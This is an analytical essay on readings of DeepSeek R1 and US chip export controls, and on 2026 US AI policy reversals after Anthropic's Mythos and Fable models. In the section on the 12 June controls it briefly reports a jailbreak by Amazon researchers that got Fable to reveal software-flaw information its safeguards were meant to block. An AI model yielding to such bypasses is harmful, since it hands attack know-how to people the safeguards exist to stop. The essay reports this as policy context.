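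DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 chips but probably owned many more. *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, a 2025 report by Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, cites two estimates. The Financial Times reported that High-Flyer, the hedge fund that owns DeepSeek, had more than 10,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips by mid-2022. The consulting firm SemiAnalysis, citing anonymous sources, estimated another 50,000 chips of the next generation and $1.63 billion in total spending on servers. If the SemiAnalysis estimate is right, the newer chips alone could in principle have supplied all of V3's training hours in two and a half days.

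The age of the chips mattered because the first American controls had a large gap. The October 2022 rules restricted only chips that exceeded limits on both processing power and the speed of connections to other chips, so Nvidia could keep selling to China by reducing the connection speed alone. It blew fuses built into finished A100s to make a legal version, the A800, and adapted the newer H100 into the H800. Former officials told CSIS that the government knew of the problem by December 2022, but it did not close the gap until October 2023. After that, the best Nvidia chip that Chinese companies could legally buy was the H20, which is worse for training models but good for running them.

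### Readings by supporters of the controls

A few weeks before R1's release, Dario Amodei and the former White House official Matt Pottinger published an article calling for stronger controls. In his later essay on DeepSeek, Amodei argued that V3's training cost was roughly what anyone following the industry should have expected. He estimated that the cost of training a model of a given quality falls about fourfold each year, and that V3 was worse than the best American models by a factor of about two on the same scale. On those estimates, V3 should have cost about an eighth as much to train as American models from a year earlier. Anthropic had spent "a few $10M's" training Claude 3.5 Sonnet. If that means $30 million, V3 cost a little under a fifth as much.

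Amodei focused on whether China could get millions of chips. He expected that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything would require that many and would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027. He wrote that the controls were never meant to stop China from getting a few tens of thousands.

Amodei's argument that the price was on trend is hard to reconcile with his claim that the controls had become more important within a week. He also thought V3 was the real innovation and R1 much less interesting, and V3 was already out when his article with Pottinger appeared. His best answer is that the first company to show the expected fall in costs was, for the first time, Chinese. That is a good reason to take China more seriously as a rival, but it was already true in December, when V3 came out.

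To his credit, Amodei named an observation that would have counted against him. If the controls had not been working, he argued, DeepSeek would probably have had a full fleet of H100s. SemiAnalysis had instead described a mixture of chips, some still legal, some bought before a ban and some probably smuggled, and he took this as a sign that the controls were working.

Lennart Heim and Sihao Huang, two policy researchers writing in the newsletter ChinaTalk, thought it was too early to judge the controls. They dated the first real restrictions to October 2023 and said Chinese companies were still running data centres they had filled before then. They argued that the controls would be tested when those companies had to replace or expand the data centres. They expected the controls to hurt Chinese AI as a whole before stopping any single model, since AI companies typically use 60–80% of their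 computing power to serve users. They also noted that DeepSeek had published results from a preview of R1 in November, two months before the shock in January.

Dean Ball also defended the controls, for a different reason. Because algorithms spread whatever governments do, he thought export rules were always unlikely to stop a Chinese company from matching an American score, and that their purpose was to deny China the computing power to serve AI to millions of people. In his view, R1 instead exposed a shortage of freely downloadable American models and the harm of a growing number of state AI bills. He had already opposed one such bill, California's SB 1047, the year before. R1 was poor evidence about the state bills he criticized. Colorado's law was not due to take effect until 2026 and Texas's bill was a month old, so neither could have slowed an American company down.

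Allen, who had been analysing the controls since 2022, conceded more than other supporters of the controls. He attributed DeepSeek's success "in large part" to flaws in the first rules and warned that even aggressive controls could not give America a lead of more than a year or two. He called for better enforcement. CSIS wanted Washington to stop large-scale smuggling and to prevent Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, and its manufacturer SMIC from offering a real alternative to Nvidia.

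### Readings by critics

Brookings listed two weaknesses in the controls that existed "even before DeepSeek": a black market in chips, and companies' freedom to rent chips in other countries. The essay drew a third from R1, arguing that Chinese engineers had learned to use computing power more efficiently than their American rivals because they could not buy all the chips they wanted. China would therefore have an advantage once it could also make advanced chips. The essay said this argument held only if DeepSeek's cost claims were accurate.

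*DeepSeek: Making Sense of the Reaction—and Overreaction* (Froman, 2025) collects comments from fellows of the Council on Foreign Relations, the think tank Froman heads. Kat Duffy feared that pressure on Chinese developers would make China the leader in cheap, energy-efficient AI, which many countries want more than the largest models. Sebastian Elbaum also thought that limited resources had probably driven some of DeepSeek's gains, such as its low-level programming to get round slow connections between chips, but he did not assess the controls.

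Someone can believe that scarcity encouraged innovation and still support the controls. In *Taking Stock of the DeepSeek Shock*, an essay for a Stanford policy centre, Mok accepted that restrictions had pushed Chinese companies to innovate, but he wanted the restrictions strengthened because he expected the gap in computing power to keep widening.

Allen gave three replies to the argument from scarcity. The first was that every leading AI company was already trying to use chips more efficiently, and High-Flyer had been doing so before the controls existed, which is good evidence that scarcity was not the only cause. The second was that critics never ask how far ahead China would be without the controls. That is a fair question, but unless someone can estimate the answer independently, defenders of the controls can use it to explain away any Chinese success, however large. The third, which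 holds only while the shortage lasts, was that Nvidia could not make enough chips to meet demand, so each one that China did not get went to another customer, usually an American one.

Allen, Heim and Huang all quoted DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, who had said in July 2024 that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". Liang had a reason to complain because he wanted more chips, but he said this six months before R1's release, when he had little to gain from influencing a debate about that model.

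### Politicians and advocates of open models

On the day Nvidia's shares fell, Trump called DeepSeek a "wake-up call" for American industry, but said it was also good news if true, because American companies could copy the method and spend less. Howard Lutnick, his nominee for commerce secretary, was much harsher at his confirmation hearing that week. ChinaTalk's *DeepSeek: what it means and what happens next* quotes him complaining that DeepSeek relied on Nvidia's chips and Meta's openly released models, and saying "It's got to end."

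Several members of Congress also wanted tighter rules. The leaders of the House committee on China, the Republican John Moolenaar and the Democrat Raja Krishnamoorthi, asked the White House at the end of January to consider restricting the H20. Senator Josh Hawley introduced a bill to cut off American help for Chinese AI. All three were already known for taking a hard line on China.

People divided over open models in much the same way. The investor Marc Andreessen praised R1 as a gift to the world. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, had said of an earlier DeepSeek model that if everyone was going to use one open model, it should be American. Kevin Xu, an investor interviewed by ChinaTalk, noted that Meta had been making this argument to regulators for years. Lutnick blamed Meta's openness for helping DeepSeek, while Ball thought America needed more openness. Ball said that models capable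 of dangerous acts, such as large-scale autonomous cyberattacks, would change the balance, but he thought neither o1 nor R1 could carry out such acts.

### Which assumptions people could check

Each interpretation of R1 depended on at least one additional assumption. People could check some of these assumptions within hours in January 2025, but others only later or not at all.

| Assumption | Who relied on it | Could people check it in January 2025? | Evidence since |
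|---|---|---|---|
| The $5.6 million left out most of DeepSeek's costs | Amodei, Allen, Heim and Huang, Mok | Yes, in DeepSeek's report on V3 | None needed |
| The figure was accurate for what it covered | Brookings | Only in part | Independent formulas give a similar number of chip-hours |
| DeepSeek trained on chips that were legal when it bought them | Ball, Heim and Huang | Only in part | DeepSeek also names H800s for R1, but the rest of its fleet remains uncertain |
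| Scarcity made Chinese engineers more efficient | Brookings, Duffy, Mok | No | Still no way to compare with a China that had no controls |
| Leading models will need far more chips | Amodei, Heim and Huang | No | Chinese companies still sought large numbers of foreign chips in 2026 |
| Washington can close the gaps in the rules | Amodei, Allen | No | Mixed |

It is now fairly clear that DeepSeek's reported cost for training V3 was plausible. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) used general formulas to estimate that training a model of V3's size would take about 2.5 million chip-hours, close to the 2.8 million DeepSeek reported. This shows that the claim is consistent with how other models behave, though it cannot prove what DeepSeek did. V3 still took less computing time to train than some American models. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) notes that Meta used 30.84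 million hours on better chips to train a model that performed no better.

There is also reasonably good evidence that DeepSeek used H800 chips. CSIS cites the analyst Ben Thompson's argument that many of DeepSeek's techniques make most sense for chips with slow connections, and the H800's connections are slower than the H100's. The design of DeepSeek's models is better evidence than its own statements, because the company would have had a motive to lie if it had used H100s, which were illegal to export to China. But these techniques show only that DeepSeek used many H800s, and it may have had H100s as well.

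Finding out whether DeepSeek had smuggled chips would not have ended the argument. Rush Doshi, a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, described two camps. The "downplayers" said that DeepSeek had a hidden supply of advanced chips, so computing power still mattered and the controls should stay. The "hypers" said that DeepSeek had obtained chips despite the controls, or innovated around them, so the controls were a mistake. Both camps could accept that DeepSeek had smuggled chips and still disagree about whether a government can stop smuggling, a question on which R1 was weak evidence. Doshi thought it was too early to loosen the rules and said that the full facts might justify tightening them.

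On enforcement, Amodei argued that smugglers could hide $1 billion of trade but would struggle to hide $10 billion or $100 billion. The few tens of thousands of chips attributed to DeepSeek were too small a quantity to test this prediction, but later evidence can test it.

### American chip policy after R1

A rule on the H20, the one important Nvidia chip that China could still buy, would be the clearest sign that R1 had changed policy. Amodei, Heim and Huang, and the two House leaders all brought up the chip within days. Mok cited a Bloomberg report that the administration was considering a ban. In April 2025 Nvidia disclosed that the government would require a licence to sell H20s to China, which in practice stopped the sales.

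R1 may have hastened that decision, but the evidence is thin. People had criticized the H20 gap before January, and according to Nvidia, the government cited the risk that the chips would end up in a Chinese supercomputer. In July 2025, during trade negotiations with China, the administration said it would allow H20 sales again, and in August it agreed to take 15% of the revenue. That December, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers, with the government taking 25%. The H200 is at least as capable as the H100, which had never been legal to sell in China.

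Nothing DeepSeek did between April and July obviously explains the reversal. In January, before he became commerce secretary, Lutnick said that Chinese use of Nvidia's chips had to end. In July he told CNBC that selling China less advanced chips would keep its developers dependent on American technology. His is the clearest change in public position among the people who reacted to R1, and it went against his reading of the event. It may reflect the administration's trade policy more than a change in what he believed.

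The reversal also went against at least one forecaster's revised view. Jordan Schneider, who runs ChinaTalk, had worried before R1 that Trump would trade the chip controls away in a deal with China. After Lutnick's hearing, he took the early signs as evidence that the controls were not necessarily up for negotiation. His original worry turned out to be more accurate.

Washington then tightened the rules again, mainly by targeting workarounds. *AI: China's Growing US Tech Eclipse* (Parekh, 2026), a newsletter that summarizes reporting by The Information and The New York Times, describes a crackdown on smuggling in late 2025, after which Chinese companies turned to renting Nvidia chips in other countries. In November 2026 the Commerce Department restricted much of this renting by requiring data centres in Brazil and four South-East Asian countries, including Malaysia and Singapore, to have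 a licence if Chinese customers use advanced chips there. Existing sites have 90 days to obtain one. Nvidia announced the same week that it would stop selling to China altogether. Beijing was already blocking imports of its chips.

The new licence rule addresses the second weakness on Brookings's list, which had nothing to do with R1. A more likely cause of the rule is Kimi K3, a newer model that the Chinese start-up Moonshot AI trained in the summer of 2026. Moonshot got the vast majority of its Nvidia computing power from data centres abroad, and those chips were vital to training the model. R1 may have made officials more alert to Chinese laboratories in general, but nobody has shown that the rule would have been different without R1.

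### The readings in late 2026

Chinese companies still have far less computing power of their own than American ones. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, used satellite images to estimate the capacity of a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia. They counted rooftop cooling equipment to estimate how much power the buildings could use, then estimated which Huawei chips filled them. They put the site's computing power at the equivalent of about 81,000 Nvidia H100s, with a 90% confidence interval from 36,000 to 141,000. The site is one of the largest AI data centres in China, but it has only about 7% of the capacity of the largest in the world, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Epoch AI, which published the estimate, expects the site to remain far behind until at least 2028.

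Comparing whole companies leads to the same conclusion. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, estimate that Nvidia will produce about 25 times as much total computing power as Huawei. They think Huawei is unlikely to catch up by 2030, partly because export controls limit its ability to make better chips. This supports Heim and Huang's prediction that the controls would constrain Chinese companies as they expanded. It also counts against any expectation that China would soon combine efficient algorithms with plentiful advanced chips of its own.

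Chinese companies have made up part of the difference by renting chips in other countries. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), a Russian report on a South China Morning Post article, puts China's remote access to foreign chips at the equivalent of one million H100s in 2026, about twelve times the Horinger site. Before the new licence rule, the figure was expected to reach 2.8 million by the end of 2027. Amodei's test was whether China could get millions of chips, and in late 2026 it nearly could, as long as it could use chips in other countries. He had argued that smuggling on that scale would be hard to hide, but renting was legal and did not need to be hidden.

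Allen's forecasts of Chinese chip production have been fairly accurate. In early 2025 he expected Huawei to have millions of its Ascend chips within a year or two. Cottier and Bye cite estimates that it had sold about 1.5 million of the two main types by the end of March 2026. The better one, the 910C, performs about three-quarters as well as an Nvidia H100, so these chips provide considerably less computing power than the same number of H100s.

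Allen also relayed reports that DeepSeek had found Huawei's chips unattractive for training but usable for running finished models, at about 60% of an H100's performance, and was adapting its models to them. This could weaken the arguments of Ball and of Heim and Huang, who expected the controls to be most effective at limiting how many people Chinese companies could serve. The problem is small for now because Huawei makes few chips.

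The quality of Chinese models is harder for supporters of the controls to explain. R1 appeared about four months after OpenAI first showed o1. In October 2026, according to Parekh, DeepSeek researchers put the gap between the best American and Chinese models at three to six months. So the gap in models has hardly changed, although the controls had three years to take effect and the gap in computing power is very large. A critic can fairly say that the controls have not slowed Chinese laboratories much in model quality.

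Supporters can reply that the controls had gaps and were poorly enforced, and some of these problems were documented beforehand. Heim and Huang warned in January 2025 about smuggling and said that Chinese companies could use foreign cloud providers without restriction. Ball pointed out that V3's output often named OpenAI as its maker, which suggested that DeepSeek had trained it on the output of OpenAI's models, a practice called distillation. American companies and their customers therefore supplied some of what the controls were meant to deny. But supporters cannot dismiss every failure as poor enforcement, because a government's repeated failure to close gaps, or its decision to open new ones as the US did in July and December 2025, is evidence about how well the policy works in practice.

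The next year should be a better test than R1 was. DeepSeek's researchers estimated that the gap could widen to nine months if American companies completely stopped distillation, which Anthropic and OpenAI have been trying to do since September. The licence rule on rented chips took effect two months later. If the gap stays at three to six months through 2027 with all these routes closed, people who think computing power is decisive should become much less confident. If it widens, they should become only somewhat more confident, because the two measures came too close together for anyone to tell whether chips or distillation made the difference.

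None of the analysts announces a change of position on the controls in their essays on R1. The only correction in the essays is from Amodei, who had said in interviews that DeepSeek had 50,000 H100s. He explains in a footnote that the reports described a mixture of H100s, H800s and H20s. He says this did not "change the situation much", but it does affect his argument a little, because a mixture that includes legal chips implies less smuggling than a fleet of only banned ones.

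## Policy reversals and changes of mind in 2026

In 2026 the American government changed its approach to AI soon after a surprising model was announced, a much clearer case than its shifts on chip controls after R1. That April Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, which was so good at finding security flaws in software that the company did not release it to the public. Until then the Trump administration had mostly left AI companies alone and tried to stop the states from regulating them. By the end of June it was deciding who could use OpenAI's newest model.

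### From Mythos to the October reversal

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| March | The Defense Department labels Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" |
| April | Anthropic limits Mythos to about 50 vetted organizations |
| Early May | Officials discuss a formal government review of new models |
| 21 May | Trump rejects a draft order hours before he was due to sign it |
| 2 June | Trump signs an order on voluntary early access to models |
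| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5, a limited version of Mythos, to the public |
| 12 June | The Commerce Department bars foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic switches both off for everyone |
| 26 June | OpenAI limits GPT-5.6 to partners approved by the administration |
| 30 June | The Commerce Department lifts the last controls on Anthropic's models |
| 9 October | Trump's AI task force tells developers to report security incidents |
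| 11 October | The Telegraph reports that companies may again share unreleased models with Britain's AI Security Institute |

The June order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave officials 60 days to design a voluntary framework. Under the framework, a company could let the government examine a powerful model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners received it. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the American electronic intelligence service, would decide which models counted, using classified tests of their hacking ability. The order stated that nothing in this part authorized mandatory licensing. Ten days after the order, while the framework was still unwritten, the Commerce Department in effect imposed a licence requirement on two Anthropic models.

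Accounts differ on how much Trump's officials changed the order after he rejected the first draft. The lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) calls the final version scaled back and says that David Sacks, Trump's former chief adviser on AI, had reportedly raised concerns. Lennett's *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (2026) calls the two versions nearly identical. If Lennett is right, Sacks delayed the order without changing it much.

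Each of these reversals could reflect a changed belief about AI, a change in the actor's interests, or a quarrel with Anthropic, the company at the centre of most of these events. The best explanation varies by actor.

### Anthropic and its warnings

Anthropic did not have to change its mind to hold back its Mythos model, since it had presented itself for years as the cautious AI company. It also stood to gain, because restricting a model reduces sales but advertises its power. OpenAI's Sam Altman called the Mythos announcement "fear-based marketing", according to Saunders in the AI politics newsletter *AIPolitics 21*. It is unclear from the decision alone whether caution or marketing mattered more.

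Two days before the Commerce Department acted, Anthropic had published an essay arguing that the government should have the power to block unsafe releases. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), it repeated that view but objected to how officials had used such a power. It wanted a process set out in law and based on technical facts. Instead, it had received a letter at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon with no details of the security concern. The two positions are consistent, but a company that asks for a government veto should expect officials to use it sometimes on evidence the company finds weak.

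### Why the White House signed an order

The best explanation for the June order seems to be that officials changed their minds about AI and hacking but kept the rest of their policy view. *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance* (Cameron, 2026) reports that Mythos partly inspired the first draft, and nearly everything in the final order concerns what Mythos could do. The order creates a clearinghouse for finding and patching software flaws, seeks better defensive tools for rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities, and has the NSA test models for hacking ability. It does not mention biological weapons or loss of control over AI, and its opening section still credits America's lead to its refusal to accept "overly burdensome regulation".

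The NSA's own interests may also have played a part, because the framework would give it an early look at tools useful for attack as well as defence. An intelligence agency would want that however dangerous it thought the models were. A quarrel with Anthropic explains little here, because the framework was open to every developer.

Critics accused the Trump administration of copying the Biden approach it had scrapped. Mike Masnick did so in May, when formal review was still only a rumour, in Techdirt's *Trump's AI Oversight Plan Is Everything VCs Claimed To Hate* (2026). Under Joe Biden, OpenAI and Anthropic had agreed to give a government institute early access to their models for standard tests. The investor Marc Andreessen said Biden's approach to AI would bring a tyranny beyond anything the Communists and Fascists had imagined, and he and his partner Ben Horowitz cited that approach as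 a reason to back Trump. Masnick argued that Trump's version would be harsher, because spy agencies would run the reviews and might be able to reject models.

The order Trump signed in June was closer to Biden's approach than to the plan Masnick feared, because companies kept the final decision. It was weaker than Biden's 2023 order in one respect, since it did not require companies training the largest models to report their safety tests to the government. Masnick's prediction came closer to being true on 12 June, when officials took a model off the market.

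The resemblance to Biden's policy makes it harder to believe that Trump's officials had opposed voluntary testing on its merits. Some may have disliked it mainly because it was Biden's. Others may have thought the danger too remote to justify it, and if so, Mythos was a good reason to reconsider.

### The controls of 12 June

The Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals from using either model, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic switched the models off for everyone to be sure of complying. Broadband Breakfast's *Anthropic Said Friday it Took Its Latest AI Models Offline* (2026) called the controls the government's most significant step so far to restrict access to advanced AI.

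Officials were worried about a jailbreak, a way of bypassing a model's safeguards. According to Saunders, researchers at Amazon, Anthropic's largest investor, had got Fable to provide information about software flaws that its safeguards were meant to block, and Amazon had told the White House. Sacks said afterwards that officials had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that they used export controls "reluctantly" when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused. Anthropic replied that the technique amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws. It said the flaws in the demonstration were minor and already known, and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them without a jailbreak.

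It is unclear whether the government's order reflected concern about AI or a quarrel with Anthropic. One sign of a quarrel is the Defense Department's "supply-chain risk" label, which Arab News' *Anthropic cuts access to powerful AI models over government 'national security' order* (2026) dates to March. Techdirt traces the hostility to Anthropic's refusal to let the military use its models for mass surveillance of Americans. Officials also acted only against Anthropic, which is suspicious if the company was right that other models could do the same thing. But officials didn't invent the warning, which came from Anthropic's own investor. They also suspected that a group linked to China had already used the same jailbreak, although Anthropic said the White House never raised China with the company.

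*US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Washington also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, which allows a rough test of why officials restricted Anthropic. Suppose that in mid-June someone thought officials were equally likely to be acting from a general fear of AI hacking or mainly from a grudge against Anthropic. She might put the chance that they would restrict a rival's model within weeks at 60% if they had a general fear and 15% if they had a grudge. The OpenAI news is then four times as likely if they had a general fear, so her probability of a grudge falls from 50% to 20%. If she thinks officials might have restricted OpenAI to make their earlier action look fair, she could raise the 15% to 30%, and her probability of a grudge would fall only to 33%.

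The way the dispute ended also suggests that officials were really worried about security. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* reports that they withdrew their demand for a licence after Anthropic made several promises about security. The controls had lasted 18 days, and officials with a grudge could have held out longer. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called the result a "fragile truce".

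Adam Thierer, a fellow at the R Street Institute, a libertarian think tank, suspected that the administration held a grudge against Anthropic. In R Street Institute's *Trump promised to bring order to AI oversight. That lasted 2 weeks* (2026), he described a "vibe shift" in the administration, whose priority had become "first and foremost taking down Anthropic", and said the vetting of models was clearly "not voluntary at all". He was speaking on 15 June, before OpenAI also limited its release under government pressure. That restriction weakens his claim that Anthropic was the main target and strengthens his claim that vetting was not voluntary.

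Saunders describes a second reading, by Thierer and Neil Chilson, that Anthropic may have won because the government had shown it could remove a model and demand a licence for its return, which was close to the power Anthropic wanted it to have. Saunders thinks this reading credits everyone with too much foresight. Thierer had long opposed central control of AI, and the June events made him more worried about it. Unlike the judges in the witch trials, he could have seen evidence against his view. If officials had left Fable on the market, the order's promise of voluntary vetting would have looked more reliable.

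Dean Ball, who had worked in Trump's administration, said he could not tell whether the controls were "lawfare" against Anthropic or extreme caution about national security. The motive was hard to identify partly because the administration was not a single actor. Sacks had reportedly fought to keep licensing out of the June order, then defended controls that amounted to licensing, publicly presenting them as a last resort in a single case.

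### Companies that asked for rules

By late June some in the industry wanted formal regulation. *Silicon Valley paid to kill AI regulation* (Constantin, 2026) summarizes a Politico report in which executives at leading AI companies called the administration's improvised controls more damaging than anything Biden had proposed. Paul Lekas of the Software & Information Industry Association, a trade group, spoke of a "real need for a formal process" and wanted to avoid one-off licences for each new model (PYMNTS, 2026: *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies*).

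Executives who opposed AI regulation under Biden and asked for it in June 2026 may not have changed what they believe or want. Suppose an executive has always preferred no rules to settled rules, and settled rules to unpredictable ones. Under Biden, the choice seemed to be between no rules and settled rules, so he opposed regulation. In June 2026, the choice was between settled and unpredictable rules, so he asked for regulation. His ranking stayed the same, and he need not think AI any more dangerous than before to support a law.

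The costs were large enough to explain the shift. Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on technology, told Politico that the controls had caused an "almost complete moratorium on new releases". He blamed officials who had dismissed the risks and so had not prepared or hired the experts they needed. Khan's politics make him a likely critic, but a company that could not release a finished model was plainly losing money.

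It is also unclear how many individuals reversed their positions. The executives in Politico's reporting were anonymous and may not be the people who attacked Biden's policy. Andreessen was still calling Biden's approach "ruinous" in the spring. Companies feared that officials would impose export controls on them if they pressed the White House for answers, so more executives may have wanted rules than said so publicly.

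Reactions abroad repeated familiar arguments. Saunders reports that the Chinese company Zhipu freely released a powerful model within a day of the shutdown. Europeans said the shutdown showed that they needed their own AI, and Indians again argued for home-grown open models. The controls strongly supported existing worries about depending on American companies, because they showed that Washington could cut off foreign users overnight.

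### The October reversal

In October the US administration withdrew its request that American companies not share new models with Britain's AI Security Institute before release, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), which cites the Telegraph. Anthropic had worked with the institute to test Fable's safeguards before the June launch, so the reversal largely restored an earlier practice.

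This decision also applied to OpenAI, so a dispute with one company does not explain it. Officials may have come to value outside testing more, or they may have needed the help. Khan had complained in June that Washington lacked experts, and Britain had a team with years of practice. The report gave no official reason, so there is no good way to tell which explanation is right.

The task force's announcement two days earlier was a bigger change, because it told developers they must report security incidents, and Trump had repeatedly dismissed binding safety requirements. In November the AP reported that staff at the government's AI standards centre had been told to report informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about the centre's independence (PBS News, *AP sources*, 2026). Officials now took testing seriously enough to want control of it, whether because they feared AI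 or because they wanted to decide which companies pass.

### Windows, focusing events and coalitions

John Kingdon's *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) explains why governments act on a problem at one moment and not another. It describes three largely separate streams: problems that officials notice, proposals that specialists have worked out, and political conditions such as elections and the public mood. When a crisis or a political change brings the streams together, a policy window opens briefly, and advocates with a proposal ready can attach it to the problem.

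Kingdon's account explains why Trump's order resembled Biden's policy without assuming that anyone had adopted Biden's views. Mythos presented an urgent problem, and companies and officials had already tried voluntary testing. The account also fits the choice of tool on 12 June, when officials facing dangerous software used a power they already had. Saunders recalls that in the 1990s the government treated strong encryption as a weapon and restricted its export, and that it later moved those controls to the Commerce Department bureau that wrote to Anthropic.

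Thomas Birkland studied focusing events, the kind that open a window for policy change. He defined them as sudden, fairly rare events that do harm or reveal the possibility of greater harm, concentrate that harm on a particular place or group, and become known to the public and policymakers at about the same time. The Exxon Valdez oil spill of 1989 is a standard example. Congress had argued over oil spill laws for more than a decade and passed one the year after the spill.

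Mythos was sudden and revealed a possible harm, but it caused no visible damage comparable to an oil-covered coastline. Anyone who used software was at risk, but software users had no particular reason to organize. Birkland found in *After Disaster* (1997) that events have more effect when organized groups are ready to use them. With Mythos, the best-organized groups were security agencies, AI companies and researchers already worried about AI, which may be why the response took place largely inside the executive branch rather than in Congress.

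In later work Birkland also asked whether governments learn from disasters or merely act after them. One sign of learning is that the new policy addresses what caused the harm. The June order does this, since its patching and testing provisions deal with software flaws. The ban on foreign nationals does it less well, because if the jailbreak was the problem, an American could have used it too. The economist Tyler Cowen also pointed out that foreigners could hire a willing American or fake their credentials.

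In the advocacy coalition framework, which Paul Sabatier developed with Hank Jenkins-Smith from the late 1980s, officials, interest groups, researchers and journalists form coalitions around shared beliefs. Their deep core beliefs are general values, such as how far to trust government. Their policy core beliefs apply these values to a whole field, for example by holding that the market should decide which models reach the public. Their secondary beliefs concern details such as deadlines, budgets and the wording of rules. Coalitions defend their core beliefs and give up secondary ones first. An outside shock can help change a government's core policy, but Sabatier did not think a shock was enough by itself. Usually a rival coalition has to use it to gain power.

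The June order matches this pattern closely. The administration gave way on early access but kept its general opposition to regulation, and the order's text rejects mandatory licences. The controls of 12 June fit less well, because requiring a licence for a commercial model conflicts with that core belief. A defender of the framework could say that officials concerned with national security temporarily prevailed over those who wanted less regulation. The split between Sacks's order and the Commerce Department's letter supports this, although nobody has shown who made the decision or how.

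The framework is hard to test because almost any change can be called a detail after it has happened, just as an auxiliary assumption can be chosen after the news. A fair test requires someone to say beforehand what the core is. Opposition to binding safety requirements is a reasonable candidate for Trump's core, since he stated it so often. If the October reporting duty lasts and the government enforces it, that would be evidence that part of the core has moved. The evidence would be weak, because reporting an incident burdens a company far less than waiting for permission to release a model. Sabatier also advised judging policy change over a decade or more, and the events here took less than a year.

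### A chief executive who wanted to slow down

In September, Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that he had become convinced "over the last few months" that spending more on preventing risks was not enough, and that companies also had to improve their models more slowly so that safety work could keep up. One of his two reasons was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer. A new belief about the pace of AI thus led to a new recommendation, as one would expect if news about AI were changing policy views.

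In a second essay on 30 November, Amodei still called stopping or pausing development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly to keep authoritarian states from building powerful AI first. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, objects to this passage in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026). He thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, much longer than America's lead over China, so he wants an immediate pause followed by negotiations. If negotiations failed and China seemed determined to race, he would have America resume development as slowly as it could without losing.

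In Sabatier's terms, Amodei kept his core belief that democracies must lead but changed his view of how fast to go. That change matters because pace is one of the main questions in AI policy.

Amodei's interests are harder to read. A collective slowdown would hurt Anthropic less than slowing down alone, and could protect a leading company from rivals. Goertzel (2026), in *The Depth-Psychology of Dario's Precalculatedly Abortive "AI Slowdown"*, treats the proposal as designed to fail. Goertzel notes that Altman and Elon Musk quickly endorsed it, that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind did so more cautiously, and that the White House pushed back. The executives' support is weak evidence of changed beliefs, since each could endorse the idea without committing to slow down first. A company accepting a delay while its competitors went ahead would be much stronger evidence.

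### Shorter timelines in November

In November many people who follow AI shortened their timelines. The evaluation group METR had spent three months inside Anthropic and concluded that the company's overall rate of progress on well-scoped tasks had doubled in a year, mostly because of its own use of AI. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) thought people were right to shorten their timelines but were mostly catching up on updates they should have made earlier. He asked what they had expected METR to say, since Anthropic and OpenAI had already described much the same thing.

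By conservation of expected evidence, METR's confirmation justified large changes of view only for people who had doubted the companies' claims. Those doubts were reasonable because AI companies benefit from appearing to progress quickly, so a careful reader could have learned something from METR's independent report.

*The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026) is one of the most detailed accounts of a change of mind. Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast on AI, wrote on 13 November that earlier in the year he would have put superintelligence at least "the better part of a decade" away. He now thought AI would match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months, and the best experts in every field by 2030. He cited METR's finding and Anthropic's report that Claude led more than 26% of its research work in August, up from under 1%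 in February. He also noted that OpenAI's heaviest users had raised their spending on AI coding agents from about $1,000 to over $7,000 a day in one summer.

Mathematics mattered most to Patel. In 2023, he recalled, models could not reliably add four-digit numbers, and in 2026 AI agents solved a Millennium problem. Proving theorems is not the same as improving AI, but Patel argued that AI research has the features that make mathematics easy for machines. Researchers can quickly measure whether a new method makes training more efficient, and they care more about results than theory.

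Patel kept the main belief behind his earlier scepticism but changed an auxiliary assumption. For a year and a half he had argued that models lack basic abilities to learn. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), a discussion released on 24 November, he said that current models were still worse than people at almost everything and that one able to solve Millennium problems could not edit his videos. But he now thought AI could become excellent at AI research without the missing learning abilities and then help to create them. One critic objected that Patel had skipped the hard part, which is defining good measures of progress. Patel replied that researchers already have several, such as how well a model predicts unseen text.

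Patel's announcement was therefore a large change of forecast. Two weeks later, his introduction to *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) included a policy recommendation that America should stop antagonizing China if a global treaty will be needed to make superintelligence go well. Patel presents this as something his two guests agreed on. Someone could have accepted this conditional recommendation before 2026, so it does not show that his own policy view changed.

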